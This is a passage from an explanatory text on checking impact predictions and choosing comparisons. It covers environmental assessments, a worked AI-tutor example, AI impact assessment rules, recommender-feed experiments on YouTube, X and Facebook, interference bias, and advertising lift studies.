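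The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines among other projects, has gone further than most agencies in limiting which effects it reviews. In an order of 18 June 2026 approving a gas project in Ohio and Pennsylvania, it said it would curtail its reviews of cumulative effects. Anchondo and Farah (2026), in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*, report the commission's reasoning that NEPA covers the reasonably foreseeable effects of the project under review, not those of separate projects.

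Congress has since changed the statute itself through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* describes it as the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. As introduced in September, the bill required agencies to consider only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project. Waters (2026), in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, explains that agencies would exclude effects that are speculative, separated by time or place, or related to other existing or future projects. Read literally, "separated by time or place" could exclude even the run-off many miles downstream that the Supreme Court had said might count. Congress amended the bill before passing it, so the September wording is only a guide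 to what agencies must now do.

The bill also limited what judges could do about a poor assessment. Bookbinder, who opposes the bill, points out in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that a court could send a deficient assessment back to the agency but could not suspend the permit in the meantime. He argues that agencies would then put minimal effort into their reviews, though he concedes that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits on these grounds. His second memo, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), reports that the November amendment kept this limit, along with a clause under which agencies need not consider research published after they announce an assessment. Large projects can take years to assess, so a prediction could be out of date by the time the agency publishes it.

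### How often the predictions come true

A wide scope is of little use if the predictions are wrong or can't be checked. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to try to check 865 predictions about 28 UK projects that had received planning permission.

| Result of the check | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
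|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

Of the 488 checkable predictions, 383 (78%) were accurate or nearly so. Those 383 make up only 44% of the 865 predictions the planners made. The true success rate is 44% if all 377 uncheckable predictions were wrong, and (383 + 377)/865, or 88%, if they were all right. The audit cannot narrow this range, because the predictions too vague to check may also have been the ones their writers were least sure about.

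The main reasons for failure were missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing. Planners could have prevented much of this with almost no extra effort by wording the predictions differently or arranging the measurements in advance. More encouragingly, Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, so the planners had at least listed most of what happened.

*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) found much worse results at US mines producing metals such as gold and copper. It compared water quality predictions in impact statements with later measurements. Every mine was predicted to comply with water quality standards. Petroleum News reports that 19 of the 25 mines studied in detail (76%) polluted ground or surface water badly enough to exceed those standards. According to a summary by Earthworks,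 a campaign group that supported the study's publication, measures meant to prevent this failed at 64% of the mines.

Kuipers and colleagues identify failed mitigation as the most common cause of harm to water, and errors in describing the rock and groundwater as another important cause. The forecasts had assumed that liners, drains and treatment plants would work. A mining company could therefore correctly predict how much acid its waste rock would produce but still misjudge the effect on the river.

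The 76% failure rate for mines is not directly comparable with the 22% of checkable UK predictions that were inaccurate. Wood and colleagues counted single predictions, whereas a mine fails if any one of several things goes wrong. If staying within the standards depended on six independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of being right, all six would be right 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Mines may also be harder to predict than the average building project, and a study published by a campaign group deserves some extra scrutiny. Still, 19 failures out of 25 is too many to explain by bad luck when every mine was forecast to comply.

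Predictions for Finnish road projects look better. For eight roads that opened after an assessment, the predictions usually matched later records on whether an effect was good or bad. In one case, planners expected a road to harm the local community, but residents found it beneficial. In several others, the expected harm did not appear. However, most forecasts gave only a direction, such as "negative for the landscape", which is much easier to get right than a number. The follow-up reports rarely compared results with predictions, and two projects skipped planned monitoring because the money had run out.

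### Writing predictions for the maths tutor

The school from the earlier example can begin by drawing the causal paths it has in mind. On one path, pupils finish their homework sooner, solve fewer problems on their own and do worse in the exam. On another, pupils who used to give up on a hard problem now understand it, carry on and do better in the exam. The average effect depends on which path is stronger, and drawing both makes it harder for the school to look only for the one it hopes to see.

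Next, the school sets a boundary. The table gives one way to do it.

| Possible effect | Kind | Study it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils finish homework sooner | Direct | Yes | First link in the chain, and easy to record |
| Pupils pass or fail an exam without help | Indirect | Yes | The outcome the school cares about most |
| Teachers set longer homework | Indirect | Yes | Could hide or increase the effect on practice |
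| Pupils do less unaided work across all subjects | Cumulative | Yes | Each app may have a small effect while the total is large |
| Pupils choose fewer science courses later | Indirect | Not yet | Choices are two years away |
| Private tutors in the town lose work | Indirect | No | The school cannot act on it |

The last row uses a test like the one in Justice Sotomayor's opinion, which ties the duty to study an effect to the power to do something about it. This is a sensible rule for a school with a small budget, but private tutors may still lose work even if the school leaves that effect out. A city government deciding whether to buy the AI tutor for every school would have reason to include it. The company that sells the AI tutor might leave out longer homework, arguing that teachers decide how much to set. They do, but if they set more because pupils finish sooner, the AI tutor is still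 one of the causes.

The school then has to write its predictions. An assessment might state that "the tutor may affect learning". That sentence is compatible with any exam result, so it would join the 377 predictions that nobody could check. A version that someone can check would be:

*In the December maths exam, taken without help, the pass rate among Year 9 pupils given the tutor in September will be 0 to 8 percentage points higher than among similar Year 9 pupils without it. If it is at least 2 points lower, the school will switch off full solutions before the spring term.*

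This prediction includes a quantity, a population, a date, a comparison and a threshold for action. The school uses the range to test whether it understands the tutor, and the threshold to decide what to do. In the earlier example the difference was −3 points, so the prediction was wrong and the school should act. With a difference of −1, the prediction would also have been wrong, but the school would leave the tutor as it was. The school should set the range and the threshold before the exam, because afterwards a head teacher who has already paid for the tutor may find reasons to accept −3. The school also needs enough pupils to tell a real difference of this size from chance.

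Predictions about the earlier links in a causal chain help explain a bad result. The school might predict that pupils with the tutor will still solve at least 20 problems a week on their own. If they solve only 8 and exam results fall, lost practice is a plausible explanation. If they solve 25 and results still fall, the school should look for another cause, perhaps that the tutor teaches methods the exam does not reward.

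The example of the mines suggests also checking that safeguards work in use. Suppose the school expects to prevent lost practice by having the tutor give a hint before any solution. It should predict the exam result with and without this rule, and check that the rule works in use, because pupils may learn to type "I still don't get it" three times until the answer appears. If the company replaces the underlying model in January, the December result applies only to the old version, which is a reason to repeat the trial after major changes.

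### Impact assessments for AI

Several laws and standards now call for impact assessments of AI systems, but their requirements for follow-up are weaker than those for the assessment. Under Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, public bodies and certain companies must assess how a "high-risk" AI system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm and what they will do if harm occurs. The Act's duties take effect in stages over several years, and those for high-risk systems are among the last.

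The Act screens systems by its list of high-risk uses. The list covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including those whose results steer a pupil's learning. A state school would therefore probably need an assessment for an AI tutor that grades pupils and chooses their next exercises. It might not need one for a tutor that only answers questions, even though pupils could lose just as much practice with it.

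Article 72 of the AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and users of the system must monitor it too. But the main purpose of this monitoring is to check that the system still complies with the Act. Article 27 does not require a school to predict a quantity or to compare the prediction with what happened. The duties are also split, with the school writing the assessment and the provider running the main monitoring programme.

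The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to elections, public health and children. These assessments must cover their recommender systems. The companies must also take effective measures against the risks, undergo a yearly independent audit and publish reports. This yearly cycle is closer to continuous follow-up than the AI Act's assessment before first use. But a platform can report every year that its feed "may affect" teenagers' well-being without predicting by how much, which leaves no prediction to check the following year.

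ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems on individuals and society. It advises them to monitor and review an assessment after completing it. The standard sets no requirements, so an organisation can use it and skip the monitoring and review unless a contract or regulator requires them.

Two research frameworks from 2026 focus mainly on the stage after release. CIRCLE turns the concerns of people who use or live with a system into things that evaluators can measure, then combines field tests with longer-term studies. FRAME, the subject of *Real-World AI Evaluation*, calls for large trials in which researchers observe how people use AI in their ordinary work and trace the path from an output to its results. Both would supply the data that Wood and colleagues often found missing. Neither is binding, though, so a company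 that expects an unwelcome result can decline to take part.

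## Choosing what to compare with

In its prediction for the maths tutor, the school compared pupils who use it with similar Year 9 pupils who don't. But pupils without the tutor might work from a textbook alone, search the web or take private lessons. An effect is always relative to an alternative, so changing the alternative can change the size of the effect and even its sign.

### One tutor, four comparisons

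In the earlier example, 57% of the pupils with the tutor passed the exam, compared with 60% of those without it. Suppose the pupils without it searched the web when they got stuck. Suppose also that the school had set up three more groups, all alike at the start, with these invented results:

| Pupils who used | Pass rate | Effect of the AI tutor by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| a textbook only | 54% | +3 points |
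| web search | 60% | −3 points |
| the previous version of the AI tutor | 52% | +5 points |
| a human tutor for an hour a week | 68% | −11 points |

The company could advertise that its product raises the pass rate by 3 points, a critic could reply that it lowers the pass rate by 3 points, and both could be right because they are comparing the product with different alternatives.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A school considering cancelling its subscription needs to know what its pupils would do instead. If they would search the web, the relevant figure is −3. The company's engineers need to compare the new version with the old one to decide whether to release it. A government choosing between AI tutors and human tutors should compare what each option achieves for the same money. If a human tutor costs 20 times as much, the budget pays for one pupil in 20, and the other 19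 go on searching the web. The pass rate would then be 0.05 × 68 + 0.95 × 60 = 60.4%, so the AI tutor's disadvantage is 3.4 points, not 11.

Claims about harm depend on the comparison in the same way. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if the first page of search results explains it equally well. An evaluator who compares the chatbot's users with people who have no information will overstate the harm.

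The comparison can also change without anyone noticing. If pupils in the group without the tutor start using a free chatbot at home, the school is then comparing two AI products.

### What audits and panels miss

The longest-running debate about comparisons is in research on recommender systems. Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme political videos. Testing this requires knowing what the same viewers would have watched otherwise, which the two usual methods do not show.

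One method is an audit with dummy accounts, also called sock puppets. *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023) describes an audit that used 100,000 of them. Each account first watched videos of a single political leaning to give YouTube a history to personalise from. The researchers then recorded the homepage and followed the trail of "up next" videos. The first homepage recommendation matched the account's leaning 65.5% of the time for far-right accounts and 58.0% of the time for far-left accounts. Recommendations became only slightly more extreme along the trail, but 36.1% of the accounts received some from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels.

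Those figures describe what YouTube offers to an account that accepts every recommendation. Manoel Ribeiro, a researcher whom Iyer quotes, praised the audit's quality and scale but cautioned that the accounts did not have real people's histories. Real users also ignore many of the videos YouTube recommends.

The other method is a panel study, in which researchers record what real people watch over many months. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of such studies. On average, people did not watch more radical videos over time or as a session got longer, and what they watched on YouTube closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web. This suggests that people's own tastes matter a great deal. But the records contain only the videos people clicked, so they don't show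 what else YouTube recommended or what people would have watched without recommendations.

Suppose a dummy account follows every recommendation and 30 of its 100 videos are highly partisan. If a person with the same history would have chosen 40 such videos, following the recommendations reduced the number by 10. If the person would have chosen 10, following them added 20. An audit provides the dummy account's number and a panel provides the person's, but neither provides both for the same viewer.

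### The counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi and colleagues obtained both numbers by giving dummy accounts the histories of real people. They started from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They drew 24,871 histories from the heavier YouTube users, each a run of 120 videos that one person had watched. They then chose 125 "focal users", of whom 32 watched almost only centrist political content and 93 watched low, medium or high amounts of far-right content. Only about 1% of the histories fell in the far-right group, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two.

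For each focal user, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos in the same order. By the end of this learning phase, YouTube had the same evidence about the tastes of all four. For the next 60 videos, they followed different rules:

- The control bot went on watching what the real person had watched.
- The "up next" bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
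- The "random homepage" bot picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers repeated the procedure between two and three times per person on average, because YouTube does not always give identical recommendations to identical histories. They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. Then they subtracted:

preference = average score of the control bot's videos − average score of a recommendation-following bot's videos.

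Because the bots shared a history, the gap between them reflects whether the person or the recommender chose the later videos. If the control bot averages 0.15 towards the right and the "up next" bot averages 0.09, the person chose videos that were 0.06 more partisan than the recommender's. A negative gap would mean the recommender picked more partisan videos than the person did.

The average gap was positive for all three rules, so following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the real people chose. In a regression that accounted for each viewer's history, the gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for "up next" and 0.016 for the random sidebar, on a scale where the standard deviation between videos was 0.08. It was small for centrists and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and it did not change as the bots watched more videos.

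A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adapts when tastes change. Bots with a far-right viewing history switched to a centrist person's videos. Far-right recommendations had almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the audit Iyer describes, because recommendations can become slightly more extreme along a trail and still be milder than what the viewer would have picked.

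The experiment covers only desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content, so it can't settle whether earlier complaints were justified. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. A more basic limit is that the experiment measured only which videos the bots watched. Bots have no opinions, so it can't show whether recommendations change what people believe, and a mild video may persuade more viewers than an extreme one.

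The choice of comparison also limits the result. The real people were shown YouTube's recommendations and presumably clicked some of them, so the control bot represents ordinary use of YouTube, not YouTube without a recommender. Many of these people had probably used the site for years before 2021. If recommendations had helped form their tastes in that time, the subtraction would count those tastes as the viewers' own preferences.

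### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that measured opinions directly and tested whether an algorithm's influence lasts after people stop using it. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers used this setting to run the experiment without the company's help.

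The researchers recruited active US users of X through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed each person already used. Of these users, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological feed. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, with equal probability, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

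Because people started on different feeds, the study was effectively two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched the algorithm off with those who left it on.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this for a smaller group that installed a browser extension, and found 89% on the assigned feed. The main results are *intention-to-treat effects*, which compare the groups as assigned, including people who did not comply. Estimates for compliers alone were very similar.

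| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
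| Followed a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of switching on except the last are statistically significant at the 5% level, while none of the effects of switching off are. About three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison, so a shortage of participants does not explain the difference. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

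The accounts that people followed may explain the asymmetry. The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that each person would see on either feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common on the algorithmic feed, posts from political activists were 27% more common, and conservative posts were about 20% more common. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appeared in their chronological feeds, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of what they read stayed the same.

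This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The experiment randomised who changed feeds, but not which feed people started on. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were somewhat older and better educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. Randomisation therefore gives stronger support for the results in each column of the table than for the difference between the columns.

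The direction of the effect may also depend on the time and place. Several experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praise the method but warn against applying the result to other countries. One, Walter Quattrociocchi, argues that an algorithm built to hold attention could amplify other political views where those attract more engagement.

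### Why removal does not measure introduction

The experiment on X illustrates a general problem with studies that take a system away. Three situations are involved: people who never had the system, people who have it, and people who had it and lost it. Two different effects follow:

effect of introducing = outcome with the system − outcome if people never had it

effect of removing = outcome after losing the system − outcome with the system.

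The two are equal and opposite only if people who lose the system end up where they would have been had they never used it. They may not, because using it can have lasting effects on their skills, their habits and the accounts they follow.

For the maths tutor, the difference could reverse the verdict. Suppose 60% of pupils who never had the tutor pass, compared with 57% of those who have it. A third group uses the tutor for a year, gets out of practice at working alone and then loses access, and 55% of them pass. Introducing the tutor lowers the pass rate by 3 points, from 60% to 57%, and removing it lowers the rate by another 2, to 55%. A school that tested only removal would see results fall and might conclude that the tutor had been raising them.

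People who lose a system may also replace it with something similar. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research on the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network. The closure had little effect on how much conspiratorial content Parler's users consumed, because they found it elsewhere. That result does not show that Parler was harmless when it opened. Similarly, the second column of the X table does not show that X's algorithm never changed anyone's mind.

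Both effects can be worth knowing. A regulator considering a ban on algorithmic feeds needs to know the effect of removing them, since most users already have them. Someone asking how the feeds have affected politics needs to know the effect of introducing them, and a study of removal may miss most of it.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

Before the X trial, the best-known evidence came from experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, one hid all reshared posts from users, and a second cut posts from like-minded sources by a third. Another experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved a random group of consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a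 chronological one.

These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Over three months, however, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The experiment tested the effect of removing the algorithm, so it does not by itself show that algorithms have little political influence, although some readers took it as evidence of that. Its result agrees with what happened when people switched off the algorithm on X.

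Researchers then disputed what the chronological feed had been compared with. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so the algorithm changed while it was the control condition. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

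By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for about half of the algorithm's published advantage. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59.1. If the changes had cut that figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 units (59.1/0.76), an advantage of 22% instead of 40.9%. The real correction could be smaller, because the drop began only on 3 November, about six weeks into the experiment, or larger, because a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

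Meta replied that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time, according to a commentary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The commentary adds that Meta returned to its earlier algorithm in March 2021. The published figure may therefore describe those three months accurately but be a poor guide to Facebook in an ordinary year. The same risk applies to the trial on X, whose owner could also have changed the algorithm without telling anyone. An evaluator who cannot keep the comparison fixed should at least record its version and the dates of any changes.

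Meta also influenced which comparisons the researchers could make. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, says in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that Meta paid for the study and did not let the academics propose changes that would have required new engineering.

Independent researchers have since found a way around that limit. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reordered participants' X feeds in real time without the company's involvement. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the software moved them up or down the feeds of 1,256 people. This changed how participants felt about the opposing party, which neither switch in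 the Gauthier trial had done. The study compared two orderings of an algorithmic feed. One component of an algorithm can therefore affect hostility even if replacing the whole algorithm with a chronological feed has no detectable effect, because the replacement changes many other things at once.

### When one person's treatment affects another

All these trials changed some individuals' feeds and left everyone else's unchanged. If X switched off its algorithm for everybody, activists who rely on it for an audience might post less or write differently. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Meta trial could not capture how ranking affects what people choose to post. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials of individuals are a poor tool for studying society-wide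 outcomes such as polarisation.

The underlying problem is interference, which can make an effect look too large. Suppose a town has many holiday flats, each with 10 bookings a month, and a website raises its fee on all of them. A few visitors stay at home, and bookings fall to 9 per flat, an effect of −1. Suppose instead that the website first tests the higher fee on a random half of the flats. Some visitors switch from the more expensive flats to the cheaper ones, so the more expensive flats get 8 bookings each and the cheaper ones 11. The measured effect is −3, because each visitor who switches counts as a loss for one group and a gain for the other.

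Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this error on the rental site Airbnb. They clustered similar listings, based on which ones people looked at in the same search. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned each listing separately to higher or lower fees. In the rest, they assigned whole clusters together, so that a listing's closest competitors usually had the same fees. Comparing the two designs, they estimated that interference accounted for 32.6% of the effect found by assigning listings separately. They treat this as a lower bound, since clustering reduces interference without eliminating it.

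Assigning whole groups is called *cluster randomisation*. It works best when most of the interference happens inside the groups, but a hundred groups of fifty people usually provide less information than 5,000 people assigned one by one. In a second Airbnb experiment, which changed the prices the site suggested to hosts, Holtz and colleagues estimated that interference made up 54% of the effect, but they had too little data to rule out chance.

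AI systems that learn from their users can also interfere with each other through training data. Suppose a video site tests a new recommender that shows more recent videos. Its users reveal which recent videos are good, and the old recommender, which trains on the same data, starts recommending those too. The old system then looks better than it would on its own, and the trial understates the benefit of the new one. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this "symbiosis bias". The quantity that the site wants is

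outcome if everyone had the new system and it learned only from them − outcome if everyone had the old system and it learned only from them.

An ordinary trial measures neither term, because each system learns from the users of both. Brennan and colleagues found signs of this problem in a large trial that assigned whole countries to a recommender that promoted recent content. In countries that kept the old recommender, people engaged more with recent content if their viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries. One remedy is to train each system only on its own users' data, but each then has less data to learn from, which may harm one system's performance more than the other's.

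For the maths tutor, interference could hide an effect. If pupils with the tutor explain its methods to friends without it, the two groups become more alike. If the teacher sets the whole class longer homework because the half with the tutor finishes early, comparing the two halves won't show the effect of the extra work. Assigning whole classes to have the tutor or not would solve the homework problem, and assigning whole schools would also keep most friends in the same group. To include more of these indirect effects, the school authority has to assign larger groups.

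Researchers cannot observe the same country under two different feeds at once, so some simulate the effect instead. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models political debate on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determines which posts users see, and the other determines whether they retweet them. When the researchers replaced the simulated algorithm with a chronological feed for everyone, simulated users retweeted less but spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of opposing camps overlapped more. Trials that survey individuals are not designed to detect this change in audience overlap.

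The evidence is only as reliable as the model, whose simulated values for the separation between audiences correlated moderately with the real ones (0.61) and were usually too high. Pisani and colleagues also treated the posts of politicians and news outlets as fixed, so the model leaves out any change in what those accounts would post under a different feed.

### Comparing before and after without randomisation

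Often nobody randomised anything. A school bought the tutor last September, and the evaluator arrives in June. The before-after-control-impact design from the bypass example is a way to make the most of this situation. It subtracts the change in the unaffected place from the change in the affected one:

effect = (affected place after − affected place before) − (control place after − control place before).

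Suppose the pass rate fell from 62% to 57% at the school with the tutor, and from 61% to 60% at a similar school without it. The estimated effect of the tutor is (57 − 62) − (60 − 61) = −4 points. Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. Using only the change at the first school would give −5, which includes the effect of a slightly harder exam. Using only the final results would give −3, which leaves out the first school's higher starting rate.

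The main assumption is that, without the change, outcomes in both places would have moved by the same amount. They don't have to start at the same level. In the example, the evaluator assumes that the first school's pass rate would also have fallen by one point, to 61%.

The assumption can fail in several ways. The first school may have lost its best maths teacher in the same year. It may have bought the tutor because results were already sliding, in which case they would probably have fallen further anyway. Or it may have bought the tutor after one unusually bad year, and results would have recovered without help. Interference is also a threat. If a new road drives birds from one wetland to the control wetland, the design counts each displaced bird twice, as in the example of the holiday flats.

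The estimated effect also depends on whether changes are compared as numbers or percentages. Suppose the wetland beside the bypass falls from 100 pairs of birds to 85, while a smaller control wetland falls from 50 to 45. Comparing numbers of pairs gives an estimated effect of −15 − (−5) = −10 pairs. But the control wetland lost 10% of its birds. If the larger wetland would also have lost 10% without the road, it would have had 90 pairs, so the estimated effect is −5 pairs. The evaluator has to decide whether places tend to change by equal numbers or equal percentages, preferably before seeing the results, so that a preferred answer doesn't influence the choice.

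Evaluators can partly check the assumption by collecting several years of earlier results. If the two schools' pass rates rose and fell together for five years before the tutor arrived, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so without it. Several control schools are better than one, because a single school may have had an odd year. The design does not work when a company releases an AI system to everyone on the same day, because no unaffected place remains to compare with. If the company releases it region by region and publishes the dates, evaluators have a control group until the rollout ends.

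## Detecting small effects in noisy outcomes

An evaluator who has chosen the right comparison can still miss an effect because of chance. Suppose the school's two groups have 200 pupils each, and 57% pass with the tutor compared with 60% without it, a gap of six pupils. Even if the tutor had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

Advertisers have struggled with this problem for longer than most. An ad can pay for itself by persuading one viewer in several thousand, and people's spending varies enormously for reasons unrelated to ads.

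### How a lift study works

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes how Facebook runs lift studies for advertisers. Facebook auctions each ad space as a user scrolls. It randomly assigns everyone in the target audience to a test group or a control group, and enters the advertiser's ad in auctions for both. When the ad wins, Facebook shows it to test users but shows control users the runner-up, which is the ad they would have seen without the campaign.

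Many test users never see the ad, because they don't open Facebook during the campaign or because other advertisers outbid the one running the test. Those who do see it are more active online, and Facebook picks people who seem likely to buy, so comparing only them with the whole control group would be misleading. Facebook therefore compares the whole test group with the whole control group, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing that effect by the share of test users who saw the ad gives the average effect on those who saw it, as long as being in the test group doesn't affect users who didn't see it.

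In an example from *How Good Is Your Firm at Measuring Advertising ROI*, a presentation by two Meta employees (Bhargava and Swanson, 2023), 45 of every 100,000 users in the test group took the action the advertiser wanted, compared with 33 of every 100,000 in the control group, a difference of 12. Only 37% of the test group saw the ad, so the effect was 12/0.37, or about 32 per 100,000 viewers. Those viewers took the action at a rate of 79 per 100,000, so without the ad the rate would have been about 47. The *lift* is the effect as a share of that baseline, 32/47, or roughly 70%. The presentation reports 73%, and rounding can explain the difference.

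### Ghost ads

People who never see the ad add noise to the comparison but no effect. If one user in ten would see it, the intention-to-treat effect is a tenth of the effect on viewers, and a study that measures it needs roughly ten times as many people as one that compares only viewers with control users who would have seen the ad. Those control users are hard to identify.

Advertisers used to show the control group a charity's ad, which somebody had to pay for. This method fails on platforms that direct each ad to the people most likely to respond to it. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes a hypothetical campaign for expensive shoes, with an ad for a sea turtle rescue charity as the control. The platform would soon show the shoe ad to people who like fashion and the turtle ad to people who like nature, so the two groups of viewers would no longer be alike.

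With *ghost ads*, control users see whatever the platform would normally show them. In the background, the platform runs a simulated auction that includes the shoe ad and records each time the ad would have won. On Google's display network, a website can still reject the winning ad, and Google cannot observe whether a website would have rejected an ad it never sent. Google therefore uses the same simulation to predict who will see the ad in both groups, and compares the predicted viewers in one group with those in the other. If it compared actual viewers in one group with predicted viewers in the other, the groups would no longer be comparable.

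Johnson and colleagues ran a two-week trial with a sports retailer that advertised to recent visitors to its website. The trial cost $30,500 and had 566,377 predicted viewers. The ads raised sales by 10.8% and site visits by 17.2%, both clearly more than chance would produce. Intention-to-treat estimates had variances 5.9 to 16.4 times as large as estimates based on predicted viewers, so a study relying on them would have needed about ten times as many users to be as precise.

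A chatbot developer could use the same idea to test a new way of answering questions about medicines. Most users never ask such a question, so the developer would record who does in both groups and compare only those users, starting from each person's first such question. Later questions are a less reliable starting point because the new answers may change what people ask next. The developer could not restrict the comparison to people who follow the advice, because nobody knows which control users would have followed advice they never received.

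### Looking for 35 cents

*Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) uses a hypothetical campaign, based on typical figures from 19 retail experiments at Yahoo, to show how hard the problem is. Over two weeks, the retailer's customers spend $7 each on average. The standard deviation of spending across customers is $75, because most buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The retailer hopes the ads will raise sales by 5%, or $0.35 per customer. Half of that is profit, and the ads cost $0.14 per customer, so the return on investment would be 0.175/0.14 − 1 = 25%.

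To tell an effect from chance, statisticians divide it by its *standard error*, the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. With N people in each group, the result is

t = √(N/2) × effect / standard deviation.

With two million users in all, N is 1,000,000 and the expected t is 707 × 0.35/75 = 3.30. With 200,000 users, N is 100,000 and the expected t is 1.04. Lewis and colleagues count a result as statistically significant if t is above 1.65. Because t varies around its expected value from trial to trial, the larger trial would detect the effect about 95% of the time and the smaller one 26% of the time.

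The smaller trial's standard error is about $0.34, so only estimates above $0.55 are significant, and these overstate the true effect by at least 58%. A manager who hears only about the significant trials will think the ads work much better than they do.

Even the larger trial shows little more than that the ads had some effect. If its estimate is exactly $0.35, the 95% *confidence interval* (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from $0.14 to $0.56. At the low end, the retailer loses about half of what it spent on the ads, and at the high end it earns a return of about 99%.

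In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 experiments with large US retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of ad spending in total. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. They estimate that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks, such as five million people observed for two weeks. Small firms and new products may be easier to study, because their sales may vary less relative to the average.

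### Why observational data fail

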